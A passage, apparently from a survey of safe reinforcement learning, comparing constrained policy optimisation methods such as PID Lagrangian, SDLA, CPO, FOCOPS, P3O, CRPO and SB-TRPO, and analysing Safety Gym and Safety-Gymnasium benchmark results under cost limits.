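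The integral term is still necessary. Suppose that holding the cost at the limit requires λ = 0.5. A purely proportional rule with K_P = 0.05 gives λ = 0.5 only while the cost is 10 over the limit, whereas the integral term can keep λ at 0.5 when the cost is at the limit.

In the spring equation, a proportional term of strength β adds β∇g∇gᵀ to A, which can never reduce the friction. In the three-route example it adds friction of 900β, so the share m settles at one half even though the frontier is straight there. The derivative term is harder to analyse, and Stooke and colleagues warn that it may cause instability. They show that the new terms do not change the solution, but they tuned the gains by hand and do not prove that training converges for any particular values.

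Noise in the measured cost makes the tuning harder. Their batches held about 13,000 steps, or roughly 13 episodes, so a few bad episodes could change the average cost a lot. They therefore smoothed the proportional and derivative terms and measured the rise in cost over 15 iterations instead of one.

### What the PID experiments found

Stooke and colleagues tested the update on four Safety Gym environments, each named for its robot, task and difficulty level. The limit was 25 for PointGoal1, 50 for CarButton1, 200 for DoggoButton1 and 50 for DoggoGoal2. They tried a wide range of integral gains K_I, each with a proportional gain K_P of 0, 0.25 or 1, and averaged four runs per setting. Ordinary PPO, trained on reward alone, far exceeded all the limits.

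Each setting's score was the total amount by which the cost exceeded the limit, summed over all iterations. On all four tasks, proportional control reduced this total for every K_I below about 0.1. Above that, the fast integral term dominated and K_P made little difference.

In the DoggoGoal2 runs without proportional control, a larger K_I made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, but it also lowered the return. With proportional control, most of the oscillation had shrunk to the noise level once K_I exceeded 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high until K_I reached about 0.1. A designer can therefore choose K_I from a range of about three orders of magnitude.

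A comparison of K_I = 0.001 and K_I = 0.1 on DoggoButton1 shows why a large K_I lowers the return. At 0.1, the weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), kept jumping between its extremes of 0 and 1. When the weight is near 1, the policy update almost ignores reward, so the agent learns little about the task in that iteration. Proportional control with K_I = 0.001 kept the weight fairly steady, so the agent could learn from reward throughout.

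The total excess measures safety during training, but an agent that never moves would score perfectly, so it has to be read alongside return. On DoggoGoal2, Stooke and colleagues plot final return against total excess and call the upper edge a Pareto frontier. Proportional control extended this frontier to combinations of high return and low excess that the gradient update never reached. This frontier differs from the one between return and episode cost, and it does not show whether the final policies had costs close to the limit.

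Stooke and colleagues tested the derivative term on DoggoButton1 with a cost limit of 200, and then on two tasks where they loosened the limit after 5 million steps, from 10 to 35 in PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 in CarButton1. Loosening the limit lets the agent take more risks, and without derivative control the cost can overshoot the new limit. With derivative control, the cost rose more gradually and overshot less. A gradual rise gives a human supervisor more time to step in. The results are presented as training curves, not a table of numbers, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Spoor and colleagues found that PID updates can reduce oscillation but need careful tuning to do better consistently across tasks.

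### Adjusting for scale

The right λ depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change the best policy, but the λ that leads to it becomes ten times as large, as do the suitable gains. The relative size of reward and cost can also change during training.

Stooke and colleagues therefore multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the gradients' lengths, ‖∇J_R‖/‖∇J_C‖, so that both have the same length. In PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10 and kept the gains at K_I = 0.001 and K_P = 0.1. The three settings trained very differently without rescaling, but their curves were nearly identical with it. An alternative that compares how far each gradient would move the action probabilities also worked, though less evenly.

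Rescaling changes what λ means. At any sloping point on a smooth frontier, the gradients of return and cost point in the same direction, because otherwise a small change to the policy could raise return without raising cost. If they also have equal length, they cancel at λ = 1 at every such point. A λ above 1 then moves the policy towards lower cost, and a λ below 1 moves it towards higher cost. This suits a controller that repeatedly compares the cost with the limit, since 1 is always roughly the right value.

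Chen and colleagues adjust the learning rate of the policy. They first trained PPO-Lagrangian with λ held fixed on a task in which a simulated car drives under a cost limit of 10. At λ = 1, a policy learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003, and at λ = 5 the reverse was true. A larger λ makes the penalised objective steeper, so steps of the same size are more likely to overshoot. From bounds on the resulting error they derive two rules:

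learning rate = H₁/(λ + H₂) or H₁/(λ + H₂)²

With H₁ = 0.001 and H₂ = 3, the values they use for the first rule, the learning rate falls from 0.00033 at λ = 0 to 0.000125 at λ = 5. Dividing the objective by 1 + λ, as OmniSafe and Stooke and colleagues do, has the same effect as the first rule with H₂ = 1 if the policy takes plain gradient steps. Under Adam, the division has little effect because Adam corrects for the size of the gradient. A lower learning rate still shortens the step.

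Chen and colleagues tested both rules on four tasks with five runs each, using FSRL's default PID gains for λ. Their rules beat all four constant learning rates they tried on two tasks and roughly matched the best constant rate on the other two. Chen and colleagues used the same H₁ and H₂ on every task, which is an advantage over retuning a constant rate each time.

They also varied H₁ and the constant rate from 0.2 to 4 times their original values on the car task. Over the eight settings, the average return was 514 for the constant rate and 529 and 531 for the two rules. Return varied less than half as much between settings under the rules as under the constant rate. The average cost was within the limit of 10 in five of the eight settings for the constant rate, four for the first rule and five for the second. The rules made return less sensitive to tuning, but on this task they did not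 make training more likely to meet the limit.

### Computing λ from the latest batch

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains why solving for the best λ after every batch fails as an alternative to small corrections. For a fixed policy with average cost c and cost limit d, the Lagrangian depends on λ only through λ(d − c). This term is linear in λ, so its minimum is always at one end of the allowed range. If λ can go up to 10 and the limit is 25, a cost of 24.9 gives λ = 0 and a cost of 25.1 gives λ = 10. Better cost estimates do not prevent this jump, since it occurs even if c is exact.

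Gradient updates avoid the jump by moving only part of the way at each step. They still oscillate because λ interacts with a policy that is also changing, as Yu and colleagues say. Both problems occur together when the learning rate of λ is very large, which is probably why the weight on cost jumped between its extremes when Stooke and colleagues set K_I to 0.1.

The remedy, Structural Dual Adaptation (SDLA), replaces the straight line with a curve that has a single lowest point:

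τ·log E[exp((R − λC)/τ)] + λ(d − c) + λ²/(2β)

R and C are the return and cost of one episode, E is the average over the batch, and τ and β are settings. Unless λ is at either end of its range, the minimum satisfies

λ = β(c + m − d)

where m is a second average of the episode costs that gives more weight to episodes with a high R − λC. If every episode costs the same, m equals c and λ = β(2c − d). With β = 0.1 and a limit of 25, λ is 0 up to a cost of 12.5, then rises steadily to 1.5 at a cost of 20 and 2.5 at a cost of 25. The penalty thus starts well before the cost reaches the limit. It also depends only on the latest batch, so no past violations accumulate.

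Without an accumulated term, however, the cost can settle above or below the limit. In the same example, if holding the policy in place takes a λ of 0.5, the cost settles at 15, 10 under the limit. If it takes a λ of 4, the cost settles at 32.5. Yu and colleagues prove bounds on the violation and the lost return, and a larger β tightens the first but loosens the second. Training reaches the exact constrained optimum if β equals the optimal λ divided by m, but a designer would have to know the optimal λ to set β this way. SDLA needs no learning rate for λ, but β still needs tuning.

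Yu and colleagues compared SDLA with PPO-Lagrangian on simulated running robots with a cost limit of 25 and five runs for each method. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the cost exceeded the limit in 38.7% of logged updates with PPO-Lagrangian and 6.7% with SDLA. On Walker2d, which has two legs, the figures were 41.7% and 13.0%. The final returns on Ant were almost equal, at 3,206 and 3,200. On both robots, SDLA changed λ by about ten times as much per update as PPO-Lagrangian, even though SDLA's update rule is smooth.

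Part of the improvement comes from starting the penalty early. A simpler version that always starts the penalty at half the limit violated the limit in 24.8% of updates on Ant, about midway between the rates of the two methods. The running tests did not include PID updates, which can also raise λ before the cost reaches the limit.

On HASARD, a set of tasks with first-person camera images, Yu and colleagues did include PID. In one task with a cost limit of 50, SDLA earned a reward of 19.5 at a cost of 12.8, and PID earned 9.0 at a cost of 49.8. But PPO with no constraint earned only 9.7. It could have followed the same policy as SDLA, so it must have been far from the best policy on this task. A better λ is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between SDLA and PID. The figures for methods other than SDLA also came from archived runs.

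### Guarantees for the average and for the last policy

The plain gradient update bounds how far the average cost can exceed the limit. Each update adds at least η times the excess (the cost minus the limit, which can be negative) to λ, so the excesses over a whole run sum to at most the final λ divided by η. If η is 0.035 and λ starts near zero and ends at 2, the sum is at most about 57, or an average of at most about 0.1 over 500 iterations. The cost can still oscillate severely, since costs that alternate between 0 and 50 meet a limit of 25 on average.

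Chen and colleagues prove results of this kind for their adaptive learning rates. In the long run, the cost averaged over all the policies in training is at most the limit, and the average return falls short of the optimum by no more than two terms. One is the average error in optimising the policy. The other, where B is the largest possible cost in one step, is

η(B + (1 − γ)d)² / (2(1 − γ)²)

With γ = 0.99, B = 1 and η = 0.035, this second term is at least 175. An agent that earns at most 1 per step has a discounted return of at most 100, so the bound is too loose to be informative at this learning rate. Bringing the term near 1 would require an η of 0.0002 or less, and λ would then change very slowly. To derive their learning rates, Chen and colleagues also assume that the penalised objective is strongly convex in the network's parameters, which they concede is generally false in reinforcement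 learning.

A developer usually deploys the last policy, so some researchers look for guarantees that the sequence of policies itself converges. Yu and colleagues prove this for SDLA on problems with finitely many states and actions, if the objective also rewards randomness in the policy and β is small enough. A β that makes training converge may not make it converge to the right policy. Their experiments use neural networks, which the theorem does not cover.

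Dongsheng Ding and colleagues published policy-gradient methods with last-iterate convergence in 2023, and Alessandro Montenegro and colleagues published another in 2024. Yu and colleagues group both with the regularised methods, which add a term to the Lagrangian to stabilise training. In the three-route example, a basic version of this changes λ at the rate α(J_C − d − ελ) instead of α(J_C − d), so that λ decays slowly when the cost is at the limit. This adds friction of αε to the spring equation, and the robot's mixture of routes settles. But λ now stops changing when the cost is ελ above the limit. A larger ε makes training settle sooner but further from the limit, so the designer has to choose ε as well. She could lower the limit by ελ to compensate, but she does not know the final λ before training.

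## Other ways to hold a cost limit

In PPO-Lagrangian, λ carries over from one iteration to the next, so it can be far too low for a policy that has just learned a high-reward but dangerous behaviour. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) avoids this problem by computing the multiplier from scratch at every update.

### Solving for the best small change

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, built CPO on TRPO. Let Δ be the change in the network's parameters, g the gradient of the return, b the gradient of the cost, and c = J_C − d the current excess. Each update solves

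maximise gᵀΔ subject to c + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

The first condition requires the predicted cost to stay within the limit. The prediction is linear, assuming that cost keeps changing at its present rate. The second condition is TRPO's restriction on how far the action probabilities may move, where H measures how strongly the parameters affect those probabilities. With a single cost, the problem has an explicit solution, a step in the direction H⁻¹(g − λb), where λ is the multiplier for this update alone.

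When the policy is so far over the limit that no permitted step can bring it back under, CPO takes a recovery step in the direction −H⁻¹b, which lowers the cost as fast as possible and ignores reward.

The linear prediction is one reason the cost can drift over the limit. Suppose a policy has a single parameter, a cost of 24 and a limit of 25, and its cost is rising by 10 per unit of the parameter. CPO allows a step of 0.1, which would raise the cost to 25 if that rate stayed constant. If the rate grows by 200 per unit, the step adds another 1 and the cost reaches 26. The next update corrects most of the excess and brings the cost to 25.1. In a large network, however, new errors keep arising as long as the policy keeps changing.

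Sampling adds a second error. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 40, the average over 20 episodes is typically off by about 9. If the measured cost is 20 when the true cost is 29, the program will let the cost rise by another 5. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, point out a third error, which comes from approximating H⁻¹ because H is too large to invert.

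Even without the linear approximation, CPO would have to predict the new policy's cost from the states that the old policy visited. Achiam and colleagues prove that if an update solves this version of the problem exactly, the new discounted cost is at most

d + √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε. Even an ε of 0.1 would allow an excess of 140, which is more than the total discounted cost can be if each step costs at most 1. The guarantee is therefore too loose for a designer to predict how far over the limit CPO will go.

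To create a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues added the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to each step's cost. CPO then held this padded cost under the limit, which almost entirely made up for its approximation errors. In two tasks with a simple point robot, the cost that CPO constrained settled almost exactly at the limit. A Lagrangian method with the same kind of policy update often went over or under the limit during training. When a four-legged robot had to circle inside a safe zone, the Lagrangian method roughly met the limit until about iteration 350. Then the robot learned to run, and the cost jumped before λ had adjusted.

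### Solving for the action probabilities first

First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS) starts from nearly the same problem as CPO, but solves it for the action probabilities instead of the network's parameters. The solution is

π*(a|s) = π(a|s) · exp((A_R − λA_C)/T) / Z(s)

where π is the current policy, A_R and A_C are the reward and cost advantages, T controls the size of the change, and Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Take the earlier example of cutting across a hazard, with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3. With T = 1.5, the exponential is 1.40 at λ = 0.5 and 0.51 at λ = 1, so the robot would cut across more often in the first case and less often in the second.

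The network may not be able to produce π* exactly, so FOCOPS takes ordinary gradient steps that bring the network's probabilities closer to π*, and skips states where those probabilities have already changed too much. This avoids the errors caused by the linear prediction and by H⁻¹, but not the sampling error.

Computing the best λ and T for each update is also impractical in large problems. Zhang and colleagues keep T fixed and train λ with the usual gradient update. The practical version of FOCOPS therefore has the same delay in λ as PPO-Lagrangian. The two methods differ mainly in how they update the policy.

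FOCOPS was tested on six simulated robots with speed limits, using ten runs per task. Its final cost was within about 3% of the limit on five robots and 7.5% under it on the sixth, a humanoid. CPO's final cost was under the limit on every robot, by 21% on the humanoid and 1% to 5% on the others. FOCOPS had the higher return on all six.

On the task of circling with a four-legged robot, the cost limit was 50 and all four methods finished with average costs between 49.9 and 50.4. Their returns were 391 for CPO, 417 for TRPO-Lagrangian, 637 for PPO-Lagrangian and 966 for FOCOPS. The first three methods were far below the true frontier, since FOCOPS reached 966 at about the same cost.

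### Charging only for the excess

Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O) uses a penalty that is zero below the limit. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define an objective for each update that amounts to

return − κ·max(0, cost − d)

"Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning" proves that maximising P3O's penalised objective gives the same solution as the constrained update if the penalty coefficient κ is at least as large as the optimal multiplier. P3O can therefore use a rough value of κ, where an ordinary penalty would need the right multiplier λ.

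The robot with three routes shows why. Between costs of 10 and 40, each extra unit of cost adds 0.13 to its return. With a limit of 25 and κ = 0.5, there is no penalty up to a cost of 25, and each unit beyond that incurs a penalty of 0.5. The best choice is therefore a cost of exactly 25, as it is for any κ above 0.13. An ordinary penalty of 0.5 on every unit of cost would make the robot always take route B, at a cost of 10.

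This works only if the penalty applies to the average cost. If it applied to the excess in each episode separately, route C would score 22 − 0.5 × 15 = 14.5, and the robot would always take route B, which scores 18.

The designer still has to choose κ without knowing the slope of the frontier. In the same example, a limit of 5 needs κ to be at least 0.8. A very large κ would meet this requirement, but P3O estimates the effect of each update from states that the old policy visited, and the worst-case error of that estimate grows in proportion to κ. One version of P3O raises κ step by step up to a maximum. Zhang and colleagues found that a fixed κ gave good results across different tasks once they had rescaled the advantages to a standard size.

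Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO) combines an excess-only penalty with the ordinary Lagrangian. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, keep the gradient update of λ but use a larger multiplier while the policy is over the limit:

λ + α·max(0, J_C − d)/‖b‖²

The extra term resembles the proportional term of the PID update, except that it is smaller where cost is more sensitive to the policy's parameters. Suppose α is 0.3 and the cost is 10 over the limit. If the cost gradient b has length 2, the extra multiplier is 0.75, and if it has length 10, the extra multiplier is 0.03. With a step size of 1, the extra term lowers the predicted cost by 3 in both cases. A fixed gain would overcorrect where cost changes quickly or undercorrect where it changes slowly.

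Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25 and five runs per task. CSPO's average cost met the limit on all nine. On the four navigation tasks, its final cost was between 23.4 and 24.4, and it had the highest return of any method that met the limit. The lead was small, and on both goal tasks its confidence interval for return overlapped with that of APPO, another Lagrangian method with an added penalty. CPO and FOCOPS, which had tracked the limit closely in their original tests, exceeded it on both goal tasks. CPO finished at costs of 26.9 and 27.4, and FOCOPS at 30.8 and 31.0.

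CSPO did less well on some running robots. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, its return was 2,008 at a cost of 15.5, while FOCOPS had 2,871 at 20.3. On Hopper and Swimmer, CSPO finished at costs of 7.1 and 4.8, leaving most of the permitted cost unused. Belouadah and colleagues set α to 0.85 for running tasks and 0.3 for navigation, so CSPO still needs some tuning. They propose making α proportional to the excess instead.

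### Switching between reward and cost

Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization (CRPO; Xu et al., 2020) has no multiplier. If the estimated cost is at most d plus a small tolerance, it takes one step to raise reward; otherwise, it takes one step to lower cost. The policy therefore tends to move back and forth around the limit plus the tolerance. CRPO switches between the two kinds of step immediately because there is no λ to lag behind the cost.

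Xu and colleagues prove that, for one standard kind of policy step, both the shortfall in return and the excess cost shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T iterations, so halving the bound on the excess cost takes four times as many iterations. For a comparable Lagrangian method, the bound shrinks as 1/T^¼, so halving it takes 16 times as many. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from the iterations in which the estimated cost was acceptable, so a developer who deploys the last policy does not get it.

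Switching works badly if the policy is almost always over the limit, because then nearly every step lowers cost and the agent hardly learns the task. CPO's recovery step has the same weakness. This matters most for a limit of zero, which is appropriate if any violation would be a catastrophe. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) illustrates the weakness with a small decision problem. In effect, a robot earns its reward by entering a room, where it must choose between a safe move and a risky one. Early in training it sometimes makes the risky move. The recovery step makes the robot enter the room less often, because this lowers the cost fastest. Wagner and colleagues prove that the robot never enters more often than it did at the start. If it began by entering half the time, it can earn at most half the best possible return, even though entering and then moving safely has zero cost.

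When the cost limit is zero in a Lagrangian method, the gradient update can raise λ but never lower it, because the cost can never be below the limit. If λ becomes too large early in training, it stays too large.

Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO) requires only part of the possible cost reduction at each update. It computes one step that would raise reward as much as possible and another that would lower cost as much as possible, then blends them to achieve a fraction β of the largest predicted cost reduction. If the reward step would raise cost by 2 and the cost step would lower it by 4, then with β = 0.75 the blend must lower cost by 3, so it consists of 1/6 of the reward step and 5/6 of the cost step. Setting β = 1 gives an update equivalent to CPO's. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version with β below 1 and finitely many states and actions converges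 to the lowest possible cost and to the best return available at that cost.

They compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, setting the other methods' cost limit to zero. On Car Circle, SB-TRPO had a return of 7.5 at a cost of 0.28, while CPO had a return of 0.96 at a cost of 0.98. The update directions support the explanation about recovery steps. CPO's updates were mostly at right angles to the reward gradient or pointed away from it, whereas SB-TRPO's were mostly at 60 to 70 degrees to it. But on Hopper, SB-TRPO and CPO had nearly equal returns at almost no cost, so recovery steps do not always hurt performance.

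No method came close to zero cost on the harder navigation tasks. On the second-level goal task with the Point robot, SB-TRPO had a return of 2.4 at a cost of 18, and about a third of its episodes included a violation. CPO had a return of −1.5 at a cost of 9.3, and FOCOPS had a return of 6.5 at a cost of 88. Varying β between 0.6 and 0.9 produced a nearly straight frontier between SB-TRPO's return and its share of episodes without a violation. But β is not a cost limit, and Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that a designer cannot directly set a positive limit, such as 25, in SB-TRPO.

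### Showing the agent its remaining budget

All these methods constrain or penalise average cost. Sauté RL (Sootla et al., 2022) adds the remaining cost budget to what the agent observes. The budget starts at the limit, and each step's cost reduces it. Once it falls below zero, a large penalty replaces the normal reward. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO can then train the agent without a multiplier.

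If training succeeds, every episode stays within the limit, so the average cost will usually be below it. The return is then lower than the best return possible under an equal limit on average cost, just as the robot with three routes earned less without its coin. In practice the penalty is finite, and a neural network policy may still exceed the limit in some episodes.

Users can also change the limit after training by starting the tally at, for example, 10 instead of 25. An agent trained with a limit of 25 has often had 10 units left, but usually late in an episode, so it may not have learned to spread 10 units over a whole episode.

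### One policy for many limits

A policy can also take the cost limit as an input, so a designer can compare several limits without training a separate agent for each. The simplest approach is to add the limit to the agent's observations and train with a few different values. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) finds that this often fails at limits between or beyond the trained ones, and proposes a method called CCPO.

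CCPO begins by collecting data with policies trained for a few limits. Its critics, which predict future reward and cost, have the form

Q(s, a | d) = ψ(s, a)ᵀz(d)

The features ψ describe the state and action, and the weights z depend only on the limit. The critics can therefore estimate values for a limit of 30 from data collected at 20 and 40. CCPO then calculates improved action probabilities for many limits, using a formula like the one in FOCOPS. It has to solve for the multiplier at each limit, which makes it slower than ordinary Lagrangian training. It then trains a single network to reproduce these probabilities given the state and the limit.

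Yao and colleagues trained CCPO at limits of 20, 40 and 60 and tested it at 13 limits from 10 to 70, using five runs per task. They compared it with SAC-Lagrangian, which reuses old data and was given the limit as an extra input. They also trained a separate TRPO-Lagrangian policy for each of the three limits and, at every step, combined the outputs of the two policies whose limits were nearest the test limit. The table shows how far the cost exceeded the limit on average, at limits not used in training. Costs below the limit count as zero excess.

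| Task | CCPO | SAC-Lagrangian with limit as input | Combined TRPO-Lagrangian policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.83 | 6.29 | 5.59 |
| Car-Circle | 1.49 | 12.74 | 9.14 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.47 | 14.97 | 7.23 |
| Drone-Run | 0.33 | 9.96 | 60.39 |
| Ant-Run | 3.25 | 7.76 | 0.03 |

CCPO's excess cost is small relative to its limits, which average 40. Its critics seem to be much of the reason. When Yao and colleagues removed the critics' split into features and weights, the excess on Drone-Circle rose from 0.47 to 7.74.

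These figures do not measure how closely the cost follows the requested limit, because a policy that always had a cost of 5 would score zero. Something like this may have happened with the combined PPO-Lagrangian policies on Drone-Circle, where the excess was only 0.21 but the return was 343, against 626 for CCPO. Yao and colleagues report that CCPO's return and cost changed smoothly with the limit, which suggests that it adjusted to the requested limit, but they do not give the average amount by which its cost fell below that limit.

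Combining the outputs of separately trained policies at every step is also a weak way to use them, because averaging two safe paths around an obstacle can cause a collision. Choosing one policy at random for the whole episode avoids this. If the policies trained for cost limits of 20 and 40 meet those limits exactly, choosing between them with equal probability gives an average cost of 30 with no further training. CCPO should do at least as well as random choice at limits between the trained ones. Random choice cannot meet a limit of 10, because both policies have a higher average cost.

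The Constrained Decision Transformer, which Zuxin Liu and colleagues published in 2023, learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes instead of by trial and error. It takes a target return and a target cost as inputs and predicts the actions that would achieve them. A user can therefore ask for a combination above the true frontier, which no policy can achieve. Liu and colleagues add copies of safe recorded episodes labelled with a higher return than they earned, which trains the model to miss the target return rather than exceed the target cost when it can't meet both.

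## The benchmarks and the price of a single limit

Many of the comparisons so far use Safety Gym's simulated robots and a cost limit of 25. Both date from 2019, and researchers still use them to measure how much return an agent gives up to meet a limit.

### Robots, tasks and hazards

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves in a flat plane, with one control for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two separately driven wheels, so it has to coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and it must learn to walk before it can do anything else.

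Each robot has three tasks. In Goal, it travels to a series of marked positions. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is highlighted. In Push, it moves a box to a series of marked positions.

Five kinds of object can incur a cost:

- Hazards are the circular zones that the robot can drive through.
- Vases are fragile blocks that it should not touch or move.
- Pillars are rigid obstacles.
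- Gremlins are objects that move around, so the robot has to keep out of their way.
- Buttons incur a cost if the robot presses the wrong one.

PointGoal1, the Goal task for Point at difficulty level 1, contains some hazards and a single vase, which the robot can hit without incurring a cost. Level 2 has many more hazards, and hitting its vases incurs a cost. Levels 1 and 2 together have 18 environments with costs. Another nine environments, at level 0, contain nothing unsafe, so researchers can use them to check whether an algorithm can learn the task.

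### What a cost of 25 means

By default, a step costs 1 if anything unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. A limit of 25 therefore allows 2.5% of steps to be unsafe, counting all kinds of unsafe events together. The total does not distinguish 25 brief crossings of a hazard from one stay of 25 steps, or entering a hazard from breaking a vase.

In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) report that an agent they trained on CarGoal2 had an average cost of 27.9 per episode. It spent 13.7 steps in hazards, touched vases for 2.2 steps and had vases moving for 14.3. These add up to 30.2, more than the average cost, presumably because a step with two unsafe events counts only once.

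Ray and colleagues left the choice of limit to the designer. The software reports costs but contains no limit.

The same cost limit is much harder to meet in some environments than in others. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* benchmark page reports that PPO trained on reward alone has an average cost of 56 on PointGoal1, 194 on CarGoal2 and 374 on CarButton1. Meeting a limit of 25 would require cutting these costs by 55%, 87% and 93% respectively. A result at a limit of 25 therefore means little without the cost of an unconstrained agent on the same task.

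### Three metrics

Ray and colleagues proposed three measurements for each training run: the average return at the end, the average episode cost at the end, and the cost rate. The cost rate is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. It measures how much harm the agent did while learning, which cannot be determined from the final policy.

If the average cost of a training episode is within a limit of 25, the cost rate is at most 0.025. Over 10 million steps, that rate still allows 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues preferred the cost rate to the total excess over the limit because unsafe events are harmful even when the agent is within its limit. They concede that a run whose cost oscillates widely can have the same rate as a steady one, and that a very long run can have a low rate despite a dangerous start.

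Their ranking rule puts every agent that exceeds the limit below every agent that meets it. Between two agents that meet the limit after equally long training, one is better if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure. Applied strictly, the rule ranks an agent with a return of 27 and a cost of 26 below a robot that never moves. When they compare averages over many tasks, they allow for noise around the limit.

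Returns differ in scale between environments, so they divide each one by the final return of unconstrained PPO. They scale excess cost in a similar way:

normalised excess = max(0, J_C − d) / (J_C,PPO − d)

For example, if PPO finishes with a cost of 125 and another agent with 35, the second agent's normalised excess is 10/100 = 0.1. The score cannot be negative, so a run that finishes five units under the limit does not cancel out one that finishes five units over.

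### The 2019 baselines

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on all 18 environments, with three seeds for each and a limit of 25. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. The table gives averages over all the environments, relative to PPO.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
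| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The two Lagrangian methods finished close to the cost limit but kept only 24% and 33% of PPO's return. CPO kept 78% but still had 59% of PPO's excess cost, so its higher return is not evidence of a better trade-off. Ray and colleagues attribute this excess to CPO's approximation errors. They also left out the learned predictor of unsafe states that gave CPO a safety margin in its original tests.

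PPO-Lagrangian kept 35% of PPO's return on level 1 and 13% on level 2. This drop would be expected if staying safe requires giving up more return in crowded environments. Crowding is harder to use as an explanation for the differences between robots, as PPO-Lagrangian kept 35% of the return with Point and 37% with Car, but 0% with Doggo.

Doggo can do the tasks, since it learned to walk and earned high returns with unconstrained PPO. It faces the same kinds of hazards as the other two robots, and a walking robot should be able to go around at least some of them, so a return of zero is very unlikely to be the best possible. More plausibly, the penalty discourages Doggo from moving before it has learned to walk well enough to avoid the hazards.

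Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warn that the results do not show the best each class could do. The 24% therefore measures one implementation with one set of settings, and the true frontier could be much higher.

### Safety-Gymnasium and its speed limits

The software that connected Safety Gym to its physics simulator lost support after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the environments without it and added two robots, a racing car and the four-legged Ant. It also changed the physical parameters of Point and Car to stop them shaking, so raw scores from the two benchmarks are not strictly comparable.

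The additions include six velocity tasks, in which simulated animals and humanoids earn more reward for moving faster. Each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost. Averaged over these tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 98% lower than PPO's, and its return was 45% lower.

OmniSafe provides results for 20 algorithms on these six tasks and eight navigation tasks. All results are after 10 million steps, and the constrained algorithms have a cost limit of 25. On Ant's velocity task, unconstrained PPO breaks the speed limit on about 96% of steps and has a return of 5,978. PPO-Lagrangian has a return of 3,262 and a cost of 12.

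Most of this loss seems unavoidable. Of the 16 constrained algorithms, 12 have returns between 2,900 and 3,300 on this task, and all 12 meet the cost limit. They use different methods, so it would be surprising if they all fell short of the frontier by the same amount. Allowing 25 steps of speeding makes little difference. PPO earns about 6.0 per step and PPO-Lagrangian about 3.3, so 25 faster steps would add only about 70 to the return, or 2%. The loss comes from the speed limit itself, and a cost limit of zero would allow nearly the same return.

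The navigation results vary much more between algorithms. Ji and colleagues link this to the randomness of the navigation tasks, where training also oscillates more.

### Why the observed loss is not the task's price

The price that a task sets for a limit is the difference between the best possible return without the limit and the best possible return with it. An experiment compares two trained policies instead, and either may be below the true frontier. If F(25) is the best return at a limit of 25 and F_max is the best return with no limit, then

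observed loss = (F_max − F(25)) + (F(25) − constrained return) − (F_max − unconstrained return)

The first bracketed term is the task's price, the second is how far the constrained policy falls short of the frontier, and the third is how far the unconstrained policy falls short of the best return.

The observed loss can even be negative. On PointPush1, Ji and colleagues found that the Lagrangian algorithm RCPO achieved 5.3 times the return of unconstrained PPO while meeting the limit. A limit can never raise the best possible return, so PPO must have learned this task badly. Comparing each algorithm with its own unconstrained version reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the two are more likely to share weaknesses but may not share all of them.

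F(25) is unknown, but the return of any policy that meets the limit is a lower bound on it. One simple bound comes from randomly choosing, before each episode, whether to run the unconstrained policy or keep the robot still. In the Goal tasks, a stationary robot gets no return, and it should incur no cost as long as it does not start in a hazard. If the unconstrained policy has a cost of 100, using it in a quarter of episodes gives an average cost of 25 and a quarter of its return. Constrained training is of little use if it cannot achieve a higher return than this mixture at the same limit.

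The next table shows the comparison for OmniSafe's results, with costs in brackets. The last column gives the return from random choice at the Lagrangian policy's average cost.

| Task | Base algorithm | Without limit | Lagrangian version | Return kept | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | PPO | 25.4 (55.7) | 13.0 (25.8) | 51% | 11.8 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO | 27.2 (45.9) | 18.5 (23.0) | 68% | 13.6 |
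| CarGoal1 | PPO | 33.4 (58.1) | 13.3 (21.7) | 40% | 12.5 |
| CarGoal1 | TRPO | 36.6 (55.6) | 27.0 (26.8) | 74% | 17.6 |
| CarGoal2 | PPO | 29.9 (194.2) | 1.6 (13.8) | 5% | 2.1 |
| CarGoal2 | TRPO | 32.2 (190.7) | 3.7 (40.0) | 11% | 6.7 |

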